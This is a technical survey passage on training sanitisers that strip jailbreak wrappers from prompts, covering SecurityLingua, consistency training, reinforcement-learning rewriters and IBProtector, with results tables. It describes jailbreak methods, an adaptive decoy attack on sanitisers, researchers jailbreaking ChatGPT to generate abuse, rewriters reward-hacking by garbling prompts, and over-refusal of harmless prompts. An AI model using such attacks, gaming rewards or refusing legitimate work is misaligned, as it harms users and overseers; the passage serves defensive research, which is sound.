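Running a large rewriting model on every incoming prompt is slow and expensive. A developer can instead run it once, in advance, and train a small sanitiser on its output. The large model is called the teacher, and the clean versions it writes are called pseudo-targets because they replace the true clean versions, which don't exist. The training itself is routine, so the sanitiser's quality depends mainly on what the teacher writes and which examples the developer discards.

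### Cleaning attacks and disguising requests

A teacher can make a training pair by starting from either the attack or the clean prompt. If it starts from a real attack and writes a clean version, the sanitiser S trains on the kind of input it will receive in use, but the target may be wrong. As with noisy copies, random errors do limited damage because the correct version can still be the most common. However, S also learns the teacher's consistent errors. If the teacher turns most role-plays like input B into questions about how detectives work, S will do the same, and more examples won't fix this.

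The teacher can write a disguised version of a plain request, and the plain request then serves as the target. This target is correct by construction, at least if clean text means the original text, as long as the teacher doesn't change what is requested. If the teacher adds a request for a list of tools to a question about lock-picking, the original question no longer covers the whole prompt. The inputs also come from the teacher rather than from attackers. As with back-translation, S learns to undo only the disguises in its training data, which may not include ciphers or optimised suffixes.

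(Other people can write the inputs, too. In Kaneko and colleagues' supervised warm-up, attack algorithms disguise the known requests, and for prompt injections a researcher can make exact pairs by pasting an instruction into a clean document.)

Neither direction readily produces a good pair for input C. A teacher that cleans the error log may reduce it to "What went wrong?", and a teacher that expands "What went wrong?" will write a chatty paragraph instead of an error log.

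Work on training target models gives some evidence of how much artificial inputs matter. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMAGINE, a system that disguises plain harmful requests so that a model can be trained to refuse them before attackers think of similar disguises. The team first trained one model to conceal intent, using 600 pairs of plain and disguised requests. They then trained six variants of it in turn, with a loss that made each variant's text differ from that of the earlier ones while keeping it on topic. For comparison, they made a set of simple rewrites.

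Llama 3.1 8B gained almost nothing from the simple rewrites. The attack success rate of GPTFuzzer, an automated jailbreak method, was 76% before training, 82% after training on 3,000 simple rewrites and 4% after training on IMAGINE's examples. For ReNeLLM, which wraps requests in hand-made templates, the figures were 100%, 98% and 78%. Training on an existing safety dataset with no such disguises lowered ReNeLLM's rate to 30%. So the variety of the disguises matters a great deal, but a system designed for variety can still miss a common kind of attack. A sanitiser trained on artificial inputs presumably has the same problem, though nobody has run this comparison on one.

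### SecurityLingua's data

Li and colleagues, who presented SecurityLingua at the COLM conference in 2025, create training examples both by cleaning prompts, which they call *compression*, and by disguising them, which they call *extension*. They mostly compress long prompts and extend short ones, and do both to some. This produces about 221,000 examples, roughly 122,000 harmless and 100,000 malicious. The examples come from six public datasets, but WildJailbreak supplies 161,000 of them and Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks only 1,500.

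To compress a prompt, the teacher first analyses it in up to 100 words, then extracts one continuous span that describes the central intention. The instruction requires this span to appear verbatim in the prompt. To extend a request, the teacher expands it to a set length and level of complexity, using professional, personal, imaginative or informal contexts.

The extension instruction is to add detail that makes the question "more engaging and clear", which is close to the opposite of what a jailbreak does. The teacher isn't told to hide the request, forbid a refusal or dictate how the answer must begin. The extended malicious prompts are therefore likely to be more like long-winded harmful requests than attacks, similar to Liu, Sheng and colleagues' simple rewrites. Li and colleagues train on both kinds of data together and don't say how they divided WildJailbreak between the two, so we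 can't tell from their results what the extended prompts contributed.

### A teacher that refuses

Li and colleagues preferred GPT-4o as the teacher. It worked well on harmless prompts but refused over 73.7% of the malicious ones, so they used three teachers, ordered from most to least likely to refuse. Prompts that GPT-4o refused went to Mistral Large, and those that Mistral Large also refused went to a version of Llama 2 with its refusals removed. Mistral Large handled nearly everything GPT-4o had refused, and only 0.7% of the malicious prompts reached the last model.

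GPT-4o therefore wrote the harmless targets and at most about a quarter of the malicious ones, while Mistral Large wrote most of the rest. Any difference between how the two teachers write targets coincides with the difference between harmless and malicious prompts. If Mistral Large tends to copy longer pieces, for instance, S will learn to keep more of any prompt that looks malicious, only because Mistral Large wrote most of the malicious targets.

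The quarter of the prompts that GPT-4o, the strongest teacher, did process is unlikely to be a random sample either. It presumably refused when it detected harm, so the prompts it processed were milder or better disguised. Where it failed to detect the harm in a well-disguised prompt, it may also have extracted the wrong intention and so produced a wrong training target.

The size of these biases is unknown. A small test could measure the difference in how the two models compress prompts: Mistral Large would compress a few thousand of the harmless prompts, and its targets would be compared with GPT-4o's. Using a single teacher that doesn't refuse for every prompt would remove the difference, but Li and colleagues ranked their teachers as they did because the less restricted ones were also less capable.

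Refusals are detected by searching the output for phrases like "sorry" or "cannot". A refusal that uses none of these phrases passes as a clean version of the prompt. The search may also mistake a faithful extract for a refusal, since some jailbreaks tell the model never to say "I cannot" and the extract may repeat those words.

### From the teacher's text to word labels

SecurityLingua's sanitiser is a pre-trained text encoder, a model that reads the whole prompt at once, with a small added layer that gives each word a probability of being worth keeping. It keeps the words with a probability above 0.5, in their original order. Because it generates no text, it can't refuse, answer the prompt by mistake or make anything up, all of which the rewriters discussed earlier did.

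The design comes from *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which shortens long prompts to save computing costs. Its compressor is designed to keep all the information, and Li and colleagues show why that doesn't work for jailbreaks. On the prompt about a late grandmother who used to describe how to produce napalm, LLMLingua-2 fails to separate the request from the surrounding story, whereas SecurityLingua extracts it.

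A classifier of this kind needs a keep-or-discard label for every word of the prompt, and the teacher supplies only a short text. A matching algorithm, also taken from LLMLingua-2, connects the two:

1. Label every word of the prompt "discard".
2. Take the next word of the teacher's text and look for it in the prompt. Start from the previous match and move outwards, one word to the right, one to the left, two to the right and so on, up to a set distance.
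3. Change the label of the first match to "keep", and start the next search there.
4. If nothing matches, go on to the next word.

Searching outwards helps when a word occurs several times in the prompt or the teacher has changed the word order. Pan and colleagues also reduce words to their dictionary form before matching, so that "run" matches "running".

Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulties with a 63-word prompt. The writer recalls a long friendship, mentions a shop plan that might be a bit illegal, and then asks for help with selling goods "not obtained through the legal process by running a pawn shop". The teacher's version was "Advise on running an illegal pawn shop with stolen goods." This is a good summary, but it isn't a continuous piece of the prompt, and some of its words don't appear there.

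If the search distance is long enough, the algorithm finds six of the ten words. In the order of the prompt, the words labelled "keep" are

with illegal goods running pawn shop

The sanitiser's target is somewhat worse than the teacher's text. The teacher correctly inferred "stolen" from the phrase "not obtained through the legal process". But "stolen" has no match in the prompt and the phrase has none in the teacher's text, so all six words of the phrase are labelled "discard". From examples like this, S learns to drop the evidence for a harmful intention whenever the teacher puts that intention into its own words.

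### The quality filters

Li and colleagues remove bad examples with two filters from LLMLingua-2. Let N be the number of words in the prompt, M the number in the teacher's text, h the number of the teacher's words that occur in the prompt, and k the number of prompt words labelled "keep".

The variation rate is the share of the teacher's words that don't occur in the prompt:

(M − h) / M

In the pawn-shop example, "advise", "on", "an" and "stolen" are absent from the prompt, so the rate is 4/10, or 0.4. Li and colleagues discard the 5% of examples with the highest rates, because new words may be hallucinations. But a correct inference such as "stolen" raises the rate as much as a hallucinated word would. A very bad target can also have a rate of 0. If the teacher had written "selling goods obtained through the legal process", every word would be in the prompt, but the meaning would be reversed.

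The alignment gap is supposed to catch bad labels. If the teacher used many words from the prompt but the algorithm labelled few of them, the matching has probably failed. The two papers print different formulas for it:

SecurityLingua: h/M − k/N

LLMLingua-2: h/N − k/N

LLMLingua-2 and SecurityLingua both say that perfect labels score 0. This is true of LLMLingua-2's formula when each of the teacher's words matches a different word in the prompt, because h and k are then equal. It is not generally true of SecurityLingua's formula, because h and k have different denominators. If the teacher copies M words exactly from an N-word prompt and the algorithm finds them all, the gap is 1 − M/N, which is 0 only if the teacher removed nothing.

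| Example | Gap by SecurityLingua's formula | Gap by LLMLingua-2's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn shop, all six words found | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pawn shop, only three of the six found | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 10 words copied exactly from a 300-word prompt, all found | 0.97 | 0 |
| 216 words copied exactly from a 300-word prompt, all found | 0.28 | 0 |

Missing half of the matches in the pawn-shop prompt adds only 0.05 to the gap, so in SecurityLingua's version the gap mostly measures how much the teacher cut. Li and colleagues discard the 10% of examples with the largest gaps. If their code follows the printed formula, this will tend to remove the examples in which the teacher extracted a short request from a long wrapper, which are the most useful ones for a jailbreak defence.

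The slip is understandable, because Pan and colleagues describe h/N in words as the proportion of the *compressed* text's words that occur in the original, which would be h/M. Li and colleagues' formula matches that description but doesn't fit the claim about perfect labels. The code may well do something else.

A filter could also judge the rewritten text as a whole. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a guard model that rewrites queries into harmless forms or refuses them. In its evaluation, a language model grades whether the rewrites remove harmful intent, preserve the benign part of the request and make it more useful. Such grading could catch the reversed pawn-shop target, but these criteria would also rule out the correct target, which still describes a crime. They suit a sanitiser that looks for the nearest harmless request, whereas SecurityLingua exposes the harmful request.

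### How much of the prompt the targets keep

Two more of Li and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile. In their summary of the dataset, the teacher's text is on average 72% as long as the prompt (a plain average over the rows of their table, or about 68% if weighted by the number of examples). On the test prompts, however, the finished system adds only 32 tokens on average, about 11% of the prompt's length. A classifier trained to keep around 70% of the words should keep far more than 11%, unless the test prompts are very different from the training prompts.

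The paper's worked examples fit the lower figure. The clause extracted from the 91-word dystopian novel prompt has 10 words, as does the target for the 63-word pawn-shop prompt. According to the table, however, the compressed versions of Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks keep 85% of texts of 337 to 512 tokens, which would include most of the role-play. Pan and colleagues' data also support the lower figure. Their teacher had to preserve as much information as possible from meeting transcripts, and it still cut them to 39% of their length. A teacher that had to keep only the intention would be unlikely to cut less.

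The column may instead give the share that the teacher *removed*, in which case the targets keep about 28%. This is only a guess, and 28% is still well above 11%, although long attack templates in the test set could explain some of the difference. Which reading is correct matters for reproducing the method, because a sanitiser trained to keep 72% of a jailbreak would put most of the attack into the system prompt.

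### SecurityLingua's results

When a prompt arrives, the sanitiser extracts the intention in a single pass, which takes about 25 milliseconds. The target model receives this intention in its system prompt, after the words "The user wants you to", and then receives the user's prompt unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested this on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, using four kinds of attack on each of three models (Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The average attack success rates over the twelve combinations were as follows, in per cent. The paper's text swaps the figures for erase-and-check and intention analysis, but the rows of its table confirm those given here.

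| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Perplexity filter (blocks improbable text) | 21 |
| Intention analysis | 10 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 |
| Fine-tuned jailbreak detector | 6 |
| Erase-and-check | 4 |
| SecurityLingua | 1 |

The starting figure of 35% is an average of very unequal cases. In half of the combinations, the attack succeeded at most 4% of the time without a defence, and the hand-written jailbreaks never succeeded. In the other six, SecurityLingua cut the average attack success rate from 69% to 2.5%. The hardest attack, which uses a prompt template improved by random search, succeeded between 78% and 93% of the time without a defence and between 3% and 5% with SecurityLingua.

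The defence did not hurt GPT-4's performance on the harmless questions that Li and colleagues tried. GPT-4 refused none of them, and its average score on four sets of exam-style questions was 72.0, against 69.7 without a defence. Most of that rise came from school mathematics problems. Unlike input C or a novelist's prompt, though, exam questions are short and make the user's intention plain, so it is easy to state.

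These are strong results for a method that needs so few resources, but they have limits. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security with controlled tests of its own, warns that an attack success rate depends on the whole set-up, including the target model, the implementation of the attack, the sample of prompts and the judge, and not just on the method. Here the target models were already old in 2025. Li and colleagues also don't describe any attack optimised against the sanitiser and the target model together. An adaptive attacker could write a decoy, such as a sentence asking for a summary of postal safety rules, and tune the prompt until the sanitiser extracts that sentence and drops the real request, so that the system prompt would present the attack as harmless.

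It is also unclear how much the extracted words contribute to the protection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intention with random tokens in their tests of intention analysis, most of the protection remained. A similar test of SecurityLingua would put an unrelated clause after "The user wants you to" and measure the attack success rate again. If the rate stayed near 1%, the quality of the pseudo-targets would hardly matter.

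### Machine-written pairs for detoxification

DetoxLLM, Khondaker and colleagues' system for rewriting abusive posts, also trains on pairs made in both directions. ChatGPT turned toxic posts into clean ones and clean posts into toxic ones. Because ChatGPT would normally refuse to write abuse, the researchers jailbroke it with a prompt that presents the job as text style transfer and forbids explanations. This let them use ChatGPT as their only teacher, whereas Li and colleagues needed three.

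Their filter checks meaning instead of matching words. They trained six toxicity classifiers, each on posts from a different source, and kept a pair only if at least one classifier labelled the original post toxic and all six labelled the rewrite non-toxic. Of the 9,000 pairs from the three platforms that supplied the training data (Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter), 6,712 remained. The filter removes failed rewrites but also any toxic post that all six classifiers missed, so the training data lacks the subtlest abuse.

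If a jailbreak sanitiser is meant to recover plain requests, a filter like this would discard correct targets, such as the bare question about mail fraud for B. For malicious prompts, one could reverse the test and keep a pair only if the target model refuses the clean version. The filter would then come close to defining clean text by whether the target model responds to it correctly.

Machine-written pairs compare quite well with human-written ones for training detoxification models. The product of the non-toxicity, similarity and fluency scores was 57.9 for the model trained on machine-written pairs and 50.3 for ParaDetox, which was trained on crowd workers' pairs. ParaDetox stayed closer to its input, which Khondaker and colleagues attribute to the workers' habit of just deleting the strong words. The product gives meaning no more weight than non-toxicity, so it doesn't show which pairs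 are better when preserving meaning matters most.

Some posts can't lose their toxicity without losing their meaning. Their pairs stay in the training data even though the clean side says something different. ChatGPT, given five hand-labelled examples, labels whether the two sides of each pair mean the same thing. These labels train a small classifier that warns users when the meaning has changed. SecurityLingua has no equivalent, though a similar warning would be useful for input C.

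### Training the target model on the pairs

With a set of plain and disguised prompts in hand, a developer can also skip the sanitiser and train the target model to treat both alike. This is consistency training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from a plain harmful request c and a wrapped version x. The model as it stands, f₀, answers c with a response y, usually a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

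−log p_θ(y | x)

so that the wrapped request gets the answer that the plain one got before. In the notation used for sanitisers, the trained f satisfies f(x) ≈ f₀(c), which is what a perfect sanitiser would achieve with f₀(S(x)).

Small errors in the clean version c matter less here than they do for a sanitiser, because c is used only to get an answer from f₀ and never as a target. A clumsily worded c works as well as an elegant one if it produces the right refusal. However, f₀ must answer c correctly, or the model learns to be consistently unsafe, as Irpan and colleagues point out.

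To build training data, one method takes harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and wraps them in role-plays, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. It keeps only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs for each model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode off, the method cut the attack success rate on the ClearHarm test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included both wrappers from the training data and new ones.

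The training also caused over-refusal. The trained model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, a substantial drop. Irpan and colleagues also trained a variant to match internal states instead of answers. It answered 88.3% of the same prompts, but its average attack success rate over two test sets was 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for the version trained on answers. They expect that adding suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

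Every training pair maps a wrapped prompt back to a harmful request, as in Kaneko and colleagues' supervised warm-up, so a model can do well in this training by refusing any wrapped prompt, regardless of what the wrapper contains.

A newer version changes who writes the answers. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training answer the wrapped prompt itself. A frozen copy then reads the plain request and scores that answer token by token. For each token yₜ, the training signal is

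log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. A large value means that the model has written something the copy would hardly have written in reply to the plain request, and training pushes the average down. The model thereby gets feedback on its own mistakes, whereas Irpan and colleagues' method has it imitate a fixed set of answers.

Han and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on only 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions. Against a fixed set of new jailbreaks, both methods brought attack success down from between 32% and 38% to at most 4%. They then trained an attacking model against each defended model separately, which is a proper adaptive test. It broke an average of 97% of the requests on undefended models and at most 1% on the two Qwen3 models trained by the new method. With fixed answers, the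 figures for those two models were 12% and 4%. (For the fixed-answer method overall, the paper contradicts itself. The abstract gives a defence success of 87%, the introduction has the attacker breaking 87% of the requests, and the results section puts average attack success at 5%.)

Training on fixed answers also reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the new method preserved much more of its ability. Both methods retrain the target model, so they require access to its weights and a separate training run for each new target model.

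One of Han and colleagues' examples is close to the novelist's problem. The plain request is for a phishing script that tricks people into giving away personal information. The disguised one asks for a scene in a festival screenplay in which a scammer talks a victim into revealing bank details. The model trained on fixed answers wrote the scene, and the other model refused. Han and colleagues count the refusal as the success, which is right for their data because the scene was made from the phishing request, but a screenwriter who typed the same words would also be refused.

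## Training on the target model's behaviour

Some methods avoid the errors in pseudo-targets by using no target text. They run the target model f on the output of the sanitiser S and score f's answer, so text counts as clean if f behaves correctly on it. These methods still need a formula for correct behaviour, and a sanitiser can score well on the formula while losing what the user meant.

### A reward for each kind of prompt

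Kaneko and colleagues use their supervised warm-up to give the rewriter a sensible starting point for reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. The rewriter then tries out different rewrites, and training adjusts it to favour those that score well. The aim is to maximise

E[R(f(S(x)))]

where R scores the target model's answer. For each update, S samples 16 rewrites and f answers them. If z is one of the rewrites and y the answer to it, the update follows the average of

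R(y) · ∇ log p(z | x)

which makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. This needs only f's answers, so it also works on a model behind an API.

The reward compares y with two reference texts, a good answer y₊ and a refusal y₋. Let sim be a similarity score between 0 and 1, and let b = sim(y₊, y₋), the similarity that the two references have anyway. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rewards are

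harmless prompt: R(y) = sim(y, y₊) − max( (sim(y, y₋) − b) / (1 − b), 0 )

harmful prompt: R(y) = sim(y, y₋) − max( (sim(y, y₊) − b) / (1 − b), 0 )

For a harmless prompt, the reward increases as the answer gets closer to the good answer, with a penalty subtracted if the answer resembles a refusal more than the good answer itself does. For a harmful prompt, the good answer and the refusal swap roles.

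Suppose b is 0.2, and f gives a helpful answer with a similarity of 0.8 to the good answer and 0.3 to the refusal. If the prompt is harmless, the penalty is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.125 and the reward is 0.675. If f instead refuses, with a similarity of 0.2 to the good answer and 0.95 to the refusal, the reward is about −0.74. If the prompt is labelled harmful, the helpful answer scores 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45 and the refusal scores 0.95.

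The paper describes sim only as the evaluation metric for harmless tasks, but the metric it reports for those tasks is perplexity, which isn't limited to values between 0 and 1.

The harmful prompts come from hh-rlhf, a public dataset with 39,000 training examples, and attack algorithms turn them into jailbreaks. The harmless ones come from OASST1, which has 84,000 training examples with answers written by people.

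### Updates during an attack

Automated attackers often respond to a refusal by trying a slightly different prompt, so Kaneko and colleagues keep training the rewriter after deployment to make the target model refuse these variations too. Whenever f's answer contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and uses the reward

R(y) = sim(y, y₋) − α‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for the rewriter's current parameters and θ₀ for those it had before deployment. The second term, with α = 0.01, discourages the rewriter from drifting too far. Updates happen every five prompts, and each one also replays some harmful and harmless examples from the original training data.

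Dozens of near-identical prompts from one attacker would all push the parameters the same way, and the rewriter would overfit to that attack. The remedy is called past-direction gradient damping. Let g be the new gradient and v a running average of past gradients. The method splits g into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

g∥ = (g·v / |v|²) v, g⊥ = g − g∥

It then updates the rewriter with

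g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

where λ = 0.01, and sets v to 0.8v + 0.2g. If v is (2, 0) and g is (3, 4), the repeated part is (3, 0) and the new part is (0, 4), so g′ is (0.03, 4). The update almost ignores what the attacker's earlier prompts already taught and keeps what is new.

When Kaneko and colleagues removed the damping, attack success on Llama 3 rose by 10.9 percentage points, more than when they removed any other component. Ordinary ways of preventing overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not work as well. These methods assume that training examples are independent, but an attacker's successive attempts are not independent.

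### How well the rewriter worked

The target models were Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4). The five attacks were PAIR, AutoDAN, I-GCG (a faster suffix search), TAP (which explores a tree of jailbreaks and prunes the weak ones) and LLMStinger (which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning). All five ran against the defended system. This is straightforward for PAIR, TAP and LLMStinger because they need only the system's answers, but I-GCG needs gradients, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled the rewriter.

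The table gives the results for Llama 3. Attack success is the share of answers that Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, assigned to one of seven harmful categories. Perplexity measures how poorly the target model predicts human-written answers to harmless prompts, so lower is better. Defensive Prompt Patch, a competing method, uses a genetic search to find wording that makes the model refuse more harmful prompts.

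| Defence | I-GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | LLMStinger | Perplexity, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 7.4 |
| Restoration from the answer | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 10.5 |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 8.1 |
| Trained rewriter, no online updates | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 6.8 |
| Trained rewriter with online updates | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 7.0 |

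Without online updates, the trained rewriter is only slightly better than restoration under PAIR and slightly worse than Defensive Prompt Patch under AutoDAN. The updates halve attack success under PAIR, from 0.61 to 0.31. The pattern is similar for OLMo 2 (0.88 undefended, 0.58 without updates and 0.32 with them) and GPT-4o mini (0.69, 0.43 and 0.30). Nearly a third of the attacks still succeed against the full method.

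Online updates probably help more in this test than they would in practice. The test prompts arrive as one shuffled stream of about 2,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples, and the rewriter keeps learning throughout. By the later prompts, it has trained on many refused jailbreaks made by the same method. A single attacker on a busy public service would supply a much smaller share of the traffic.

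The comparison with restoration on harmless prompts also looks unfair. In the original procedure, the user gets the target model's first answer unless the system refuses, so restoration should leave most harmless answers unchanged. But perplexity rose from 7.4 to 10.5, which suggests that Kaneko and colleagues had the target model answer the reconstructed prompt instead.

Kaneko and colleagues report that their method significantly improves answers to harmless prompts, but their table marks the improvement as significant only for GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2, not for Llama 3. The rewriter also had an advantage over rival methods because it trained on OASST1, the same collection that the harmless test prompts come from. Its rewrites may be clearer, as the researchers believe, or they may contain cues to the style of answer that OASST1's volunteers tended to write.

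Defences that read or alter the target model's internals performed almost as well as the full method. The full method's average advantage over three of them was at most 5.3 percentage points for any attack and measure, and in two cases the other defence did slightly better. The rewriter's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't need access to those internals.

### Labels, phrases and refusals

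This training needs no clean prompts beyond the supervised stage, but every training prompt needs a label and reference answers. These are easier to get than clean prompts because people have already written thousands of answers for other purposes. The label strongly affects the score. In the worked example, the same helpful answer scored 0.675 with one label and −0.45 with the other.

All the harmful prompts in the reinforcement stage are jailbreaks, while the harmless ones are ordinary questions and tasks. As with consistency training, the rewriter could therefore do well by making f refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including a novelist's role-play. Input C, the error log, is also unlike most of the harmless examples.

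The list of refusal phrases can also misidentify refusals. One entry is "I'm sorry, but I must decline your request," which could appear in a good draft when a shop owner asks for a polite email turning down a customer. The system would then classify the shop owner's prompt as harmful and train the rewriter to make the target model refuse such prompts. A refusal in words that aren't on the list triggers no update.

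Mistaken refusals can reinforce themselves in the same way. Suppose f refuses C because something in the log looks like hacking. The online update rewards the rewrite that led to this refusal, which makes f more likely to refuse the next log. Successful attacks trigger no update, because f didn't refuse them. Only the replayed training examples can therefore teach the system that a refusal was wrong. An attacker might exploit this by sending many prompts that f refuses and that resemble other people's legitimate ones. The tests included no attacks designed to manipulate the updates.

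Perplexity is a poor way to detect this kind of over-refusal. It measures how well f predicts each token of the reference answer from the tokens before it. A model that is about to refuse will give a low probability to the first token of a helpful answer, but may predict the rest well once it has been given that opening. Suppose the first token of a 300-token answer becomes 1,000 times less likely and nothing else changes. The average loss rises by ln(1000)/300, or 0.023, which raises a perplexity of 6.8 to 6.96. With online updates, the measured perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.0, which could reflect a trivial change in wording or a large increase in refusals, and only a count of refused harmless prompts would show which.

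### Choosing tokens with an information bottleneck

IBProtector, the sanitiser from Liu and colleagues that overwrites part of the mail-fraud prompt with full stops, also learns from the target model's behaviour. Because it has access to the model's internals, it can calculate directly how each choice affects the answer, without trial and error.

The idea comes from the information bottleneck principle, which says that a good summary keeps as little of its source as possible while still predicting what matters. Let y* be the right response to x, which is a refusal for an attack and an ordinary answer for a harmless prompt. The sanitiser should minimise

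α · I(x; S(x)) − I(y*; S(x))

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one text reveals about another. The first term favours discarding text and the second favours keeping whatever leads to the right response.

Neither quantity can be computed exactly for long texts, so Liu and colleagues use substitutes:

1. A small language model, TinyLlama 1.1B, reads the prompt, and an added layer gives each token t a probability πₜ of being kept.
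2. The system draws a random keep-or-discard decision for each token from these probabilities and replaces the discarded tokens with full stops.
3. The target model reads the result, and the loss measures how improbable it finds y*. A further term penalises the difference between its predictions for the masked prompt and for the original.
4. The gradient passes back through the target model to the added layer, which is usually the only part that changes.

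The keep-or-discard step blocks gradients because it is all or nothing, so training uses an approximate gradient there. The system also needs access to the target model's gradients, and both models must split text into tokens the same way.

The substitute for the first term compares each πₜ with a preset rate r:

πₜ log(πₜ/r) + (1 − πₜ) log((1 − πₜ)/(1 − r))

By default r is 0.5. The penalty is then zero for a token with πₜ = 0.5, and 0.69 for a token that the system is certain to keep or certain to discard. At this setting, the term pulls every probability towards 0.5 rather than favouring short extracts, and the target model's response determines which tokens matter. Another term penalises differences between neighbouring probabilities, to keep the extract from becoming too fragmented.

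Training used 400 PAIR jailbreaks, 400 prompts with optimised suffixes and 400 trivia questions, and took 15 to 25 minutes. The results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Vicuna-13B, no defence | Vicuna-13B, IBProtector | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: PAIR | 87.5 | 19.2 | 67.5 | 16.7 |
| Attack success: optimised suffix | 82.5 | 1.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
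| Attack success: three methods absent from training | 88.6 | 18.9 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
| Attack success: PAIR run on the defended system | 92.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 |
| Trivia questions answered | 97.8 | 96.5 | 98.7 | 97.0 |

The transfer to new attack methods is impressive for so little training data. But when PAIR could test its drafts on the defended system, it jailbroke Vicuna on more than half of 50 requests, needing 15.6 rounds on average instead of 6.1. On Vicuna, a rival defence that uses a large model to summarise the prompt did almost as well against the ready-made attacks (20.0% for PAIR and 1.7% for suffixes). Several of the rival defences normally take a vote over many altered copies of a prompt, but Liu and colleagues limited each to one copy, which weakens them.

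In the last row, a question counts as answered if f didn't refuse it, even if the answer was wrong. In one example, IBProtector deleted parts of a long question about a fried cornmeal snack, and the target model still guessed hush puppies. Trivia questions often contain more clues than the model needs, unlike C.

Liu and colleagues also propose a reinforcement-learning version for closed models. It would reward S when the target model's answer is similar to the expected one, and penalise it for straying too far from the original extractor. They didn't test it, because attacks on closed models succeeded too rarely and this kind of training needs a lot of data. The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the similarity, presumably by mistake, so maximising it would reward the wrong answers.

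### A classifier in place of the target model

Running the target model at every training step takes a lot of compute, but a classifier can replace it. In *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways of doing this for image generators, with the aim of preventing pornographic or violent pictures. Both alter the embedding vectors that the generator makes from the prompt, so neither produces readable clean text.

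PromptSan-Modify works on each prompt as it arrives and never checks the generated image. A small classifier scores the prompt's vectors for harmfulness. If the score is too high, the system uses the classifier's gradient to find the few tokens that contribute most to it, then moves only those tokens' vectors, in ten steps, in the direction that lowers the score.

In advance, PromptSan-Suffix learns a protective suffix, the reverse of an adversarial one. During training, the system appends 20 adjustable vectors to harmful prompts and generates pictures from them. An image classifier identifies the ten vectors that most influence whether a picture is harmful, and the system then adjusts those ten using the text classifier's gradient. In use, the system appends the suffix only to prompts that the text classifier flags.

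Xie and colleagues tested PromptSan-Modify and PromptSan-Suffix on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator, with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector, which also counts feet and armpits, found 659 exposed body parts in the undefended model's pictures, 43 with PromptSan-Modify and 38 with PromptSan-Suffix. The best of five rival methods, all of which alter the generator or the way it generates, left 77. On captions of ordinary photographs, both PromptSan methods were in the same range as the rivals for picture quality and match to the caption.

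PromptSan-Modify worked better when it edited fewer tokens, leaving 43 detections when it changed only the most influential ones and 71 when it could change every token. This suggests that the text classifier is an imperfect judge of the final picture, since more freedom to lower its score shouldn't otherwise make the pictures worse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a modified prompt can pass the classifier and still produce a harmful picture. The procedure resembles an adversarial attack on the defender's own classifier, since it edits the vectors until the verdict changes, and some of those edits may change the verdict without making the picture less harmful.

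Adding the suffix first and then applying PromptSan-Modify left 201 detections, far more than either method alone. Xie and colleagues suggest that the suffix causes the classifier to misjudge the prompt, which undermines the modification step. There may be a simpler explanation. Their published procedure generates the picture from the prompt without the suffix. If their code does the same, the suffix would have hidden the harm from the classifier but played no part in generating the picture.

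A user who asks for a beach scene may be content with a more modest picture than the original prompt would have produced. In a chatbot, lowering a harmfulness score this way would tend to turn the prompt into the nearest harmless request, so the chatbot would answer a question the user never asked.

### Rewards without the user's meaning

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts to a high reward without doing the intended task. It argues that a model trained hard enough on any substitute for the real goal will eventually exploit it. *SAGE* (2025) gives an example from a related task, rewriting search queries to retrieve better documents. The search engine was already so good that the rewriter earned high rewards by copying the query unchanged, and it soon stopped searching for better rewrites.

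A sanitiser's easiest shortcut is to make the prompt incomprehensible. If S turns B into scattered words and full stops, f may reply "I'm sorry, but it's unclear what you're asking." This reply resembles a refusal, so it earns a good reward, and the attack is counted as stopped if the evaluation searches for refusal phrases.

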